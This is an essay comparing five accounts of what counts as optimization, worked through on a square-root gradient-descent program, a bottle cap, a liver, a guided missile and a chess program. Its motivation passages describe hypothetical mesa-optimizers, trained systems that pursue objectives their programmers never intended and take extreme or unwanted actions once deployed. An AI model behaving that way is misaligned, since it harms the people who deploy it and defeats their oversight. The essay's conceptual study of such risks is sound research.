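# What counts as optimization: Alex Flint's account compared with those of Yudkowsky, Filan, Demski and Hubinger

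## The five accounts, applied to a program that finds the square root of two

In mathematics and computer science, optimization means finding the input that makes a function, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible. Engineers use the word more loosely, for instance when they adjust a factory to make more nails for the same money, and biologists often describe natural selection in similar terms. It is hard to say what these uses have in common, or whether a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as optimization.

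Researchers who worry about the risks of AI want to know what counts as optimization, because many of their arguments depend on the concept. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warned that a trained system might end up running a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended, and might take extreme actions as a result. Nobody can check a system for such a procedure without some idea of what to look for. Between 2008 and 2020, four blog posts and one research paper gave differing accounts of what optimization is.

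### The program

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) begins with a small program that finds the square root of two. The program looks for a number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This function is never negative and is zero exactly when x² = 2, so its lowest points are at √2 (about 1.41421) and −√2.

The method is gradient descent. The program works out the slope of the function at its current estimate, moves the estimate a little way downhill, and repeats. The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each round replaces x by

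x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1 − 0.004(x² − 2)).

At the starting guess of 1.0 the slope is −4, and the estimate moves to 1.004. The slope there is about −3.984, and the next estimate is about 1.008. Even close to √2, each round removes only 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. The program stops after roughly 1,300 rounds, when the slope falls below 10⁻⁸ and the estimate is less than a billionth away from √2.

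Few people would deny that a program that finds the square root of two is optimizing. Excluding it would be a serious objection to any account, so the important question is why it qualifies under each one.

### Scoring the answer

The oldest of the five looks at the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, wanted to quantify how small a target a mind or process hits. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be plain counting. Take the outcome x that the process achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the number of all outcomes. Then

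OP(x) = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as x).

The result is the optimization power in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such formulas, whoever gets the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, which is worth 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target. Twenty bits means a target of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky had noted in *Optimization* (2008), a slightly earlier post with the same measure.

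For the square-root program, the outcomes can be the 4,001 numbers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.001, ranked by how close x² comes to 2. The starting guess of 1.0 scores 2.4 bits before the program has done anything, because only 733 of these numbers, those from 1.000 to 1.732, do at least as well. The best answer on the grid, 1.414, scores log₂ 4,001, or about 12 bits, because no other number does as well.

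With a finer grid, in steps of 0.000001, the guess of 1.0 still scores 2.4 bits, but the score for the best answer rises to about 22, although the program is unchanged. Stretching the range from 4 to 8 adds one more bit. On a continuous range, where Yudkowsky replaces counting with integration, a perfect hit would score infinitely many bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the figure seems to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. That objection is fair for exact hits but less so for rough ones, since the finer grid left the 2.4 bits unchanged, though even there somebody has to decide which numbers count as possible answers.

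*Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes that decision explicit. It replaces the bare count with a default probability distribution over what would happen if nobody acted, and the score becomes how unlikely it is to do this well by default. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that the number of bits should measure how much the outcome would surprise an observer who assumed no optimization was going on.

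A harder problem is that a one-line program that prints the stored answer 1.414 also scores 12 bits, because the formula ignores how the outcome came about. Yudkowsky dealt with this by allowing talk of optimization only when stating a system's goal and power shortens the total description of what it does, and when no better description makes such talk unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say just that, without adding that heads is its goal. Likewise, "it prints 1.414" describes the one-line program without any mention of optimization.

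But gradient descent on (x² − 2)² also has a short mechanical description, the update rule given above. Anyone who has the rule can calculate every estimate in advance without mentioning a goal.

### Looking at the process

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (August 2018), Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples to outcome-based definitions of optimization, a bottle cap and a human liver. He didn't define optimization himself, but he argued that one should be able to tell from an algorithm's source code whether it optimizes, ideally without running it. A test of how easily an observer can predict the algorithm's behaviour can't meet this requirement, because anyone who has the code can predict all of the behaviour mechanically.

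In a paper dated 11 June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system is an optimizer. They were worried about trained models that are optimizers in this sense, which they named mesa-optimizers.

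Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2 June 2019) responded to the part of Hubinger et al.'s *Risks from Learned Optimization* that was already online. Demski thought the notion of an optimizer conflated two things, selection and control. Selection tries out explicitly given candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end, while control acts along a single path, where every choice counts and none can be undone. Demski regards both as optimization and describes them as two clusters, without formally defining either.

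### Following the whole system

In June 2020 Flint instead defined an optimizing system in physical terms, without reference to preferences, search or a mind. A system's configuration space is the set of all states it could be in. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a target set of these states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if it is perturbed along the way.

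Flint was impressed that the square-root program can recover from interference. If someone pauses it with a debugger when the estimate has reached 1.2 and overwrites the estimate with 3, the next two rounds give 2.916 and 2.840, and some 1,300 rounds later the program stops at approximately √2. Most software doesn't recover this way. Overwriting a random variable in a busy web server would probably cause a crash or a wrong answer. Flint adds that the final output would match the undisturbed run bit for bit if the program had time to converge fully. With the stopping rule in his code, the two runs end about a billionth apart, one just below √2 and the other just above, but this difference doesn't affect his point.

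A different detail does need correcting. Flint takes the basin of attraction to be every floating-point number, that is, every number the computer can store in its standard format for decimals. The update rule gives a less generous result:

| Start | Next two estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | stops at once, at 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.504, −0.507 | −√2 |
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
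| 22 | −20.42, 13.46 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.48, 40.51 | nowhere; the numbers grow until they overflow |

If the program starts at 0, it stays there because the slope is zero, even though 0 is a local maximum rather than a minimum. From small negative starting values, it converges to −√2. If it starts far from zero, its steps overshoot. Beyond √252, about 15.9, the factor in the update rule turns negative and the estimate jumps across zero. Beyond √502, about 22.4, the factor is below −1, and each step lands further from zero than the last.

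*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) derives the exact limit for a wider family of functions, in which the program adjusts two vectors until their product equals a given number. If both vectors are the single number x, the target is 2 and the step size in their notation is 0.004, their formula also gives √502. They also found that near the limit, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can change which minimum the process reaches. The table shows a milder example, in which starting points of 20 and 22 lead to opposite roots.

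None of this refutes the definition, but the basin has to be stated correctly, and Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has an outer edge. If the target is √2 alone, the basin contains every starting point from just above 0 to just short of 15.9, plus some bands further out. If the target set contains both roots, which the definition allows, the basin contains nearly every starting point within 22.4 of zero. The choice of target changes what counts as a recovery. Overwriting the estimate with −1 moves the system out of its basin if the target is √2 alone, but the system recovers if the target set contains both roots.

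Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted beneath *The ground of optimization*, objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because the tendency continues by definition as long as a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin. This is plainly right for the square-root program, which keeps no record of its past estimates, so overwriting the estimate with 3 is the same as starting at 3. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021) in effect drew the same conclusion in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, when they made Flint's ideas precise for a simple grid world of live and dead cells. They built the disturbances into the starting conditions, and a pattern is robust if it reaches its target from all of those conditions. The clause is still useful in practice as a reminder to ask in which directions the basin extends.

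The first of Flint's three questions about any optimizing system is how robust it is, meaning how many kinds of perturbation it can withstand and how large they can be. The program tolerates large changes to one number but almost none to its code. For Flint, robustness also makes optimization a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies weakly, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system qualify more strongly.

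Duality is the extent to which one can tell the engine of optimization from its object. Here that is easy, because the code and the processor change a number held in a memory cell. But Flint insists on treating the whole physical computer as the system under study, so that the analysis does not reduce to an inert number being changed by something outside it.

Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give an optimizing system a different target. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the line that computes the slope, which flips a single bit in binary, makes the program find √3 just as reliably. A ball in a valley can't be retargeted with such a small change, because one would have to move the valley.

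### How far apart Flint and Yudkowsky are

Flint names two differences between his account and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky infers a mind's power from a piece of the world it has already worked on, while Flint considers whole systems without assuming that they divide into a mind and its object. Yudkowsky also looks at how improbable the final configuration is, while Flint looks at robustness. Kosoy's review adds that improbability comes in degrees, whereas a system either reaches a target set or does not. When the square-root program's estimate is 1.3, it scores about 4 bits on the coarse grid by Yudkowsky's measure but has not yet reached Flint's target set.

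Despite these differences, Flint's account also depends on improbability, because the target set has to be small compared with the basin. Flint uses this requirement to argue that the universe as a whole is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, since it drifts towards maximum disorder and almost all of its possible configurations are already maximally disordered. Comparing the two sets requires a measure of their size, which Yudkowsky's account also needs. On a grid with steps of 0.001, the stretch from 0 to 15.9 holds nearly 16,000 numbers and the target is one of them, which gives 14 bits in Yudkowsky's formula. A finer grid would give more, so Flint's account has the same problem of choosing a grid. Krakovna and Kumar encountered this problem in their grid world, where they considered several measures of size and found none that was clearly correct.

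Yudkowsky's account already included robustness. In the fourth remark of *Measuring Optimization Power*, he writes that talk of optimization works better than a mechanical explanation when we can perturb a system too much to predict its intermediate steps, yet can still predict a narrow final outcome. This closely matches Flint's debugger example. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky observed that one can foresee that the chess computer Deep Blue will win without foreseeing its moves, while nobody can foresee where the balls on a billiard table will stop without working through all the collisions. Flint also uses a billiard table as an example of a system that does not optimize, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

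Yudkowsky and Flint differ on whether the test depends on the observer. Yudkowsky calls his an epistemic criterion, one about when a description is useful to somebody, and grants that a sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as a collection of moving parts. Suppose two people watch the square-root program while a third occasionally overwrites the estimate. The first watcher cannot see the overwriting and so cannot predict the next estimate, but can confidently predict that the program will end up at 1.414, and gains a lot by thinking of it as heading there. The second sees the code and every keystroke, can calculate the whole sequence, and gains nothing by thinking of the program that way. For Flint, the basin is a fact about the computer, regardless of who is watching.

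Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued over this. One objected that if surprise is the criterion, nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Another replied that knowledge removes the surprise but does not change the optimizer. This reply works as a defence of the bits, because they measure how improbable an outcome would be without optimization, which even a fully informed observer can calculate. It does not defend Yudkowsky's proviso, which ties the use of the word to what an observer can predict.

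Flint's definition does not depend on an observer, which also has a drawback. Take a program that repeatedly writes 1.414 into the same variable. Its basin is every floating-point number, and it recovers from any overwriting in a single round, so by Flint's definition it is a more robust optimizing system than gradient descent. Yudkowsky's proviso excludes it. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence for definitions like Flint's. It counts systems that merely settle into an attractor as optimizers, and treats the agents among them as the interesting ones.

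The accounts give more support to calling gradient descent itself optimization. Yudkowsky's measure assigns its answer 12 bits on the coarse grid, and the proviso lets an observer who cannot follow the steps speak of optimization. Flint counts the computer running it as an optimizing system, within the rim. Filan has no definition to apply, but names gradient ascent, the same method run uphill, as a clear case of optimization because one can see each round improving on the last. In this program, that is true only for starts within 22.4 of zero. Demski would class it as selection, since a thousand poor estimates do no harm and only the final output matters. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search a space of parameters and improve them by some objective, and this program does so with a single parameter. However, Flint's code computes (x² − 2)² in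 every round and never uses the result, since only the slope determines how the estimate changes. The program would run exactly as before without that line, but it would then be less clear where in it the objective is explicitly represented.

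## A bottle cap and a liver

Nearly everyone wants a definition of optimization to include gradient descent. Few people would call a bottle cap an optimizer, but some definitions include it. Daniel Filan's 2018 post is named after the bottle cap, an example Abram Demski thought of in a conversation with him. The post's second example is Filan's own liver.

### The absence test

Filan argued against a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a goal to the extent that the goal turns out much better than it would have if the system had not existed or had acted randomly. Yudkowsky's formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* doesn't mention the system's absence, but readers took it as a comparison with what would happen without the system. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a thread for people working back through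 Yudkowsky's old posts, describes the measure as how unlikely a process's goals would be to come about without the process.

A cap keeps water in a bottle. If someone removes the cap or drills a hole in it, the water will eventually evaporate or spill. By the absence test, the cap is therefore optimizing the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object and its designer did the optimizing.

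Some numbers show how badly the test goes wrong. Suppose the bottle holds ten molecules of water vapour and stands in a sealed room with 1,000 times its volume. Without the cap, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, so the chance that all ten are in the bottle is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or one in 10³⁰. In Yudkowsky's formula that is

−log₂(10⁻³⁰) = 10 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 100 bits.

The square-root program's best answer scored 12 bits on the coarse grid. Each additional molecule adds ten bits, so a cap that holds in a gram of vapour would score about 3 × 10²³ bits.

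Filan conceded that the cap isn't a compelling counterexample to Yudkowsky, whose proviso about simpler descriptions excludes it. Describing the cap as "a rigid object of this shape" explains everything it does, and adding a goal explains nothing further. But Filan was uncomfortable relying on the proviso. Some systems fall short of the best result in complicated ways that anyone with the source code can easily predict, and he thought these should still count as optimizers. The proviso might exclude a chess program with an intricate bug, for example, because its code lets us predict every blunder, while knowing that it is trying to win does not.

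Filan added the liver to get around the proviso, since a liver has no short physical description. Without his liver he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine his liver doing anything that would make him much richer. By the absence test, then, his liver is optimizing his bank balance about as well as any liver could. Filan thought it more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies metabolites, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, though he considered this a less precise account of its behaviour.

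That last remark is doubtful. A toddler has no income, yet a toddler's liver works much like a banker's. Somebody who knows what livers do can predict both, while the theory that livers maximize income doesn't help predict the toddler's. Yudkowsky could therefore say that a better description is available here too. One commenter under Filan's post suggested thinking of the liver as a health optimizer, because it affects the bank balance only through health. But the commenter recognized that the same reasoning can continue until the liver maximizes only its own exact physical effects. Stopping it requires some penalty for complicated descriptions, and a doctor and a layman won't find the same descriptions complicated.

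### Optimized or optimizing

Filan had a practical reason for wanting to find optimization in the source code. Suppose programmers train a neural network to control something, and it chooses its actions by optimizing its own measure, which has so far correlated with the reward they trained it on. If they deploy it, it may cause outcomes they never wanted. With a definition they can apply only by watching the network act, they would discover that it was optimizing too late to prevent this.

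One commenter held that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. He compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which grow, split, merge and die but don't impress anyone who knows the physics. Filan answered that he could completely understand a machine running UCB (a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs) and rebuild it at will, and it would still seem to him to be running an optimization algorithm. This is a good answer to the claim about ignorance, but it relies on his sense of what optimization looks like, which is what he was hoping someone would define.

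The following year, Hubinger and colleagues used the bottle cap to draw a distinction that Filan had only sketched, between what a system optimizes for and what something else optimized it to do. A designer optimized the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle. The cap itself runs no optimization algorithm, so it is not an optimizer, no matter how well it keeps the water in. Similarly, they say that training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but that these networks generally don't optimize anything themselves.

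They also addressed the idea that any behaviour maximizes something. One can always define an objective that equals 1 if the cap does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise. The cap scores perfectly on this objective, but we learn nothing about the cap by saying so.

A commenter under Filan's post had tried to save the absence test by appealing to the same history. Both the cap and the liver come from powerful optimizers, human designers and evolution, so perhaps passing the test shows only that a thing is "downstream" of an optimizer for that goal. Filan objected that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be none without a crust. He also thought it was wrong that the liver would still be downstream of an optimizer for his income.

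Another commenter proposed a definition closer to what Filan had asked for. An optimizer must sense the state of some system, have at least two options for acting on it, and link its sensing to its actions so that they tend to raise some objective. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and has at most one option. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account, so it doesn't count as optimizing the account. The definition is simple, gets both of Filan's cases right, and one can check most of it by inspection. Its weakness is that it doesn't settle what counts as an option. The commenter admitted that a rising bubble would be an optimizer if one says that it could have moved in another direction, and was content to leave the definition fuzzy there.

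### Flint's two answers

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats the bottle cap differently from the liver. For the cap, he takes the system to be the bottle, the cap and the water molecules. The target set contains the arrangements with all the water inside, and the basin of attraction is the same set, so the system never moves from a larger set into a smaller one. It stays where it is, like a rock on a beach whose molecules remain bound together. Flint adds that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, which he recognizes as the same point.

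Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. He considers the system made up of a person working to make money and the whole economy. The person can overcome a fair variety of obstacles, so this is an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint thinks asking whether it does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of locomotion". He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer and asking only about the system as a whole.

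Filan replied in a comment on the essay that Flint had misread his question, which was whether his liver optimizes his income. He said it does not, but he thought it pretty clear that a liver is an optimizer, since it reliably performs various tasks and keeps conditions in the body stable.

Filan's argument is stronger here. Flint's analogy with the orbit works, because two bodies pull on each other and neither has a special role. His analogy with the car is much weaker, because a mechanic can explain what the pump and the engine each contribute, and only the engine turns fuel into motion. Flint also allows that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, divide fairly cleanly into an engine and an object of optimization, so he can't hold that such questions never have answers.

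Flint's own idea of perturbation suggests a way to answer this question. If a thief empties the person's bank account, the person may work longer hours, but the liver carries on as before. If the person eats a large meal and their blood sugar rises, the liver takes up sugar and helps to lower the level. These responses are evidence that the liver optimizes for stable blood chemistry and not for income, which is Filan's conclusion. Flint could have reached it by drawing a smaller system around the liver and the blood, but he replaced the question instead.

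Filan's other demand, that one should be able to detect optimization without running the system, is harder for Flint to meet. Flint's definition concerns where a system goes from many starting points, and the obvious way to find out is to run it. Sometimes mathematics can replace the experiment, as it did for the edge of the square-root program's basin. But no method can do this for all programs, because a procedure that could determine from any program's code whether it will ever reach a given state would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Mathematical analysis is also unlikely to work for a trained network with billions of parameters. Flint's definition might well classify a dangerous controller correctly, but the people who trained the controller might have no safe way to apply the definition.

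### Who draws the sets

Flint's answer about the cap depends on making the basin equal to the target. Aryeh Englander, who works on applied mathematics and AI at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, posted comments under the essay from a colleague who saw no need to do that. She proposed taking the basin to be all arrangements of the molecules, inside the bottle or out, and imagined a cap that lets water in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule will eventually hit the cap, pass through and stay in the bottle. The bottle then counts as an optimizing system, though it wouldn't with Flint's original sets. She worried that whether the bottle counts as one depends on how an analyst describes it, even though its behavior is the same.

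Flint has a reply to this. A basin isn't something the analyst may draw at will, because it consists of the states from which the system does in fact tend towards the target. For the one-way cap that is the whole room, and anyone who includes only the inside of the bottle has left most of it out. For an ordinary cap the larger set is not a basin at all, since molecules outside stay outside. If the rule is always to take the largest basin for a given target, the two caps come out differently because they behave differently. Englander's colleague came close to this herself when she suggested requiring a basin larger than the target and letting the system's behaviour decide the rest. (A real one-way cap would need a power supply, or it would break the second law of thermodynamics. An open bottle with some silica gel in it draws in water without one, and Flint would have to accept it as an optimizing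 system of the same weak sort as a ball in a valley.)

The choice of target is more troublesome. Whenever a half-full, capped bottle is shaken, the water eventually settles at the bottom with a level surface. If the target is "water level and at rest", the basin includes all the ways the water could be moving around inside, a far larger set than the target. By Flint's definition, the bottle is therefore an optimizing system, though not one for keeping water in. His verdict on the cap applies to only one target, which someone had to choose.

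Adam Gleave made a similar point about the configuration space in another comment on the essay. One can add dummy variables to the description of any system, each of which returns to zero after every time step. The basin then includes every setting of the dummies, while the target includes only the one where they are all zero. A single dummy is enough to make the capped bottle an optimizing system. Each dummy with two settings doubles the basin without changing the size of the target, so any system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

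Flint's requirement that we describe real physical systems rules out variables that exist only on paper, but it doesn't rule out a cap with a spring-loaded button on top that pops back up whenever someone presses it. A better reply is to fix the target before adding anything. If the target is "all the water inside", it includes arrangements with the button up or down, so adding the button doubles both the target set and the basin of attraction, and they remain equal. The button changes the verdict only if the target mentions it. This reply stops an added variable from changing whether the cap counts as optimizing, but it doesn't settle how to measure the strength of optimization. In Gleave's more realistic example, a program repeatedly sets a variable to 0, and there the target has to mention the variable. Storing it in 64 bits instead of 32 squares the number of possible starting values,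 which changes the measured strength. This is the same problem as the square-root program's grid. Gleave thought one might choose the configuration space by Occam's razor, but expected the result to depend on which descriptions one finds simple to begin with.

Another problem with the reply is that if an analyst must name the target first, Flint's definition needs something much like Yudkowsky's preference ordering, which was one of the things it was meant to avoid.

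Because Flint requires the target to be smaller than the basin, he can exclude the bottle with its cap off. The ten molecules soon leave, and if someone puts one back it leaves again, so the bottle resembles a system optimizing for its own emptiness. But in a room of this size the bottle is empty in 99 per cent of all arrangements (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99), so the target is nearly the whole space. In another case the requirement seems to exclude too much. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and which loses interest once anyone has disturbed it. If the configuration space contains only the chess pieces, the AI's target equals its basin, as with the capped bottle. To see what makes the AI special, one has to include the people who might reach for the pieces and count how many it can stop.

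Stuart Armstrong had made that move nearly two years before Flint's essay, in a comment under Filan's post. Armstrong imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. The superintelligent one stays on in all of those and many more, including when people are trying to remove it, and Armstrong proposed this as the mark of a genuine optimizer. The comment linked the proposal to *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong's essay on when a symbol inside a system stands for something in the world. The proposal is very close to what Flint later called robustness, and it had the same problem. Another reader asked how Armstrong was counting circumstances, and pointed out that a boulder does better than a human in plenty of realistic ones.

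### A player with a backup

The cap and the liver pass the absence test without optimizing the outcomes in question. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan described an optimizer that fails it. He borrowed the idea from a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In one example, Alice shoots Bob by her own decision, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise.

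In Filan's version, he is playing Go well by imagining the results of various moves and choosing the ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he starts to play very badly, dies or vanishes. Removing or scrambling Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. The absence test then absurdly implies that he isn't optimizing for a win, and might even be optimizing for a loss.

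Filan thought that Flint's definition handles this case, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. It does in the sense that the game tends towards a win for Filan's side from many positions. But if Shin is part of the system, that would be just as true if Filan were asleep. Flint's definition applies to the whole system and, as with the liver, doesn't identify the player who is choosing the moves.

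A critic under the post doubted that the example works. If Filan wanted his side to win above all, then failing to hand over to Shin is a failure of optimization, and if he didn't, perhaps his goal was to win by himself or to have fun. To keep this reasoning from excusing every failure, the critic would accept only simple goals, an approach that Vanessa Kosoy has worked out mathematically. The critic also saw that this approach has trouble with agents who are uninformed or misled. Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and a woman who loves paintings might spend her life pressing a button that destroys them because everyone around her has given her excellent evidence that it creates them. Anyone who judged her goal by the results would conclude that she wanted paintings destroyed. One could judge her by what such evidence usually means, but then agents with unusual expectations would look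 foolish. The alternative is to find out what she believes, which requires looking inside the system, as Filan had wanted to do from the start.

Reviewing his 2018 post, Filan still endorsed it and its view of agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. But he thought little progress had been made on a definition. He knew of none that avoided his counterexamples and let people tell whether a controller was an optimizer without running it, and he judged that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation. Hubinger and colleagues did offer a structural definition, and it easily excludes the bottle cap, which contains no search procedure. It helps less with a liver, or with any mechanism whose workings nobody has yet worked out.

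### The verdicts

None of the five accounts counts the cap as an optimizer of the water in the bottle. Yudkowsky's formula gives it 100 bits for ten molecules, and only the proviso about simpler descriptions excludes it. Filan rejects it outright. Hubinger and colleagues say it is a product of optimization but does not itself optimize. Flint says the bottle and its contents are not an optimizing system, provided that the target is water inside the bottle. Demski supplied the cap as a counterexample, and it fits neither of his clusters because it doesn't try out candidates or make choices.

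The accounts disagree about the liver. Yudkowsky's formula gives it a high score for its owner's income, and whether the proviso cancels that score depends on whether "it cleans the blood" counts as the better description. Filan considers the liver an optimizer, though not of income. Flint counts the person and the economy together as an optimizing system and thinks the question about the liver need not have an answer. Hubinger and colleagues don't say whether a liver is an optimizer, but under their definition it would have to contain a search guided by a represented objective, which seems unlikely. Demski doesn't say either. A liver doesn't select among explicit candidates, but it does regulate the blood as it goes along, so if it fits his scheme at all, it fits under control.

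## A tree, a thermostat and a guided missile

A liver keeps the blood stable, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't compare different ways of doing so. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C, a tree grows to full size and a heat-seeking missile hits an aircraft, and none of them seems to search through options. A definition of optimization that requires search therefore excludes all four. Demski thought such a definition too narrow, and *Selection vs Control* argues partly for taking these systems seriously.

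### Selection and control

A selection process compares explicit candidates and outputs one. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a candidate solution and gradually becomes more selective. Given enough time, it could build any candidate in the space, such as any setting of a neural network's weights. Earlier tries don't affect how good a later candidate is, and a bad try wastes only computing time. The simplest selection process is a filter, which lets some things through and rejects the rest. Natural selection is far more powerful because it filters repeatedly.

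The standard example of control is a guided missile. It has sensors and fins, and it flies only one path. The sensors give it partial feedback on the way, but the full result is known only at the end, when it is too late to change anything. Every turn affects both how the flight ends and which turns are still possible.

Optimization power is much harder to measure for control than for selection. A selection process has explicit candidates and an explicit objective, so anyone can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. A guided missile flies only one path, so measuring its optimization power requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. It may also require inferring the objective, since a controller need not represent one anywhere.

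Suppose a missile passes within 10 metres of an aircraft. If the baseline is a missile that lands at a random point within 10 kilometres of the aircraft on a flat map, the share of outcomes at least as good is (10/10,000)², or one in a million. Yudkowsky's formula then gives about 20 bits. But if the baseline is the same missile with its fins locked, fired by a good pilot, it might come that close one time in eight, which gives 3 bits. Both baselines are reasonable ways to imagine the missile without its guidance. Demski's contrast is slightly overstated, because the square-root program's score also depended on the choice of grid. Still, deciding how finely to list the candidates is a smaller problem than deciding what would have happened in a different world.

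### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski orders five things roughly by how much they resemble agents, starting with the bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, along with a rule for correcting the temperature when it is off. Real thermostats represent their target explicitly, but Demski imagines versions with many sensors and responses, in which no single part represents the target. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat of this kind. It achieves complicated goals in complicated environments, with no apparent representation of those goals.

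The guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski guessed that it plans by formula rather than by search, but wasn't sure about actual missiles. Many do work this way, using a rule called proportional navigation. If the direction from missile to aircraft stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. The missile therefore measures how fast that direction is rotating and turns a few times as fast, which tends to stop the rotation. It never compares one course with another, so it would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if it represented an objective and calculated how to reach it.

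A chess program is a controller during a game, since every move matters and it can't take any back. But to choose each move, it evaluates a huge number of possible moves on a board in its memory, which is selection. Demski says putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. A program built this way also meets the search-based definition, though Demski suspects that things become agent-like somewhere earlier in the series.

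The chess program can be judged as a controller by its results against real opponents, or as a selector by how well the moves it finds score on its own evaluation of positions. A program that badly overrates its queen could be excellent at finding moves that protect the queen and still lose most of its games. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory, and thinks people who mix up selection and control are confusing the map with the territory.

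Selection and control also combine in other ways. Engineers can train a network to control a robot by testing many versions in a physics simulation, and evolution produced the plant by selection in the real world. A clever search is itself partly a controller, because each evaluation takes computing time and the search has to choose well which candidate to test next.

Hubinger and colleagues regard plants as merely carrying out heuristics that evolution selected. Demski could accept that and still object that a definition which excludes harmless bottle caps because they don't search also excludes much more powerful controllers. Demski thought a trained system of this sort might be severely misaligned, steering towards things its makers don't want without explicitly planning to betray them, but added that nobody understood such systems well enough to be confident about this. Demski proposed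 studying both systems that search and systems that don't, and explicitly declined to say that Hubinger and colleagues had missed the one true distinction.

### Trying to draw the line

Demski tested several possible criteria for separating selection from control. One is the quality of feedback, though it has counterexamples on both sides. The reasoning is that if evaluating a candidate takes more and more resources, eventually a process can't test any and has to output one untested, which is pure control. If evaluation takes no resources, the process can check every candidate and output the best. But Demski considers stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to be selection even though it relies on noisy feedback. He also counts a chess program as selection, although it can only estimate how good a move is. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still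 be a controller.

Another possible criterion is whether earlier choices change later ones. The difficult case is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling a lever doesn't change any of the machines, but Demski still counts this as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on each pull and has to balance learning about the machines against playing the one that looks best.

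The bandit suggests a distinction between offline and online optimization. People judge an offline process by its final result and an online process by everything it does along the way. An engineer may accept millions of useless training rounds in a laboratory, but wouldn't want a half-trained network serving customers on a website. Demski liked this definition of selection best, but evolution doesn't fit it. Evolution is plainly selection in Demski's view, yet it looks much more like an online process, because the earlier organisms weren't just practice for a final output.

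Near the end of the post, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Analyzing something as selection means describing what happens inside a process, while analyzing it as control mostly means describing how effective it is from the outside. But we can also judge a training algorithm from the outside, by how its one finished network performs on new data, and we can look inside a controller for beliefs and plans. The chess program is worth examining both ways. Demski remained somewhat confused about the issue, but the suggestion explains why the criteria kept failing, because each was meant to sort objects that fit both descriptions.

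Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) gives a more recent example that supports this. It describes people as using control when they are close to a goal and selection when they are far from it. A chief executive steers a company, but a high school student who wants to become one must first select among plans. A commenter replied that the student is still doing control, since the student gets only one career. The commenter's example of selection was a dancer who performs half a dozen dances for a coach, who then picks one. Each is partly right, because the student selects among imagined careers but can live only one life, just as the chess program selects among imagined moves but plays only one. Ngo's account is useful for seeing when people do each, but it doesn't draw a sharper boundary between them.

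### Flint's tree

Flint's essay discusses Demski's work with Scott Garrabrant on embedded agency, the problem of how an agent can reason about and act in a world it is part of. It doesn't mention *Selection vs Control*, which readers later compared with Flint's account. The tree is the natural place to start that comparison because Flint's definition includes it regardless of how it works inside.

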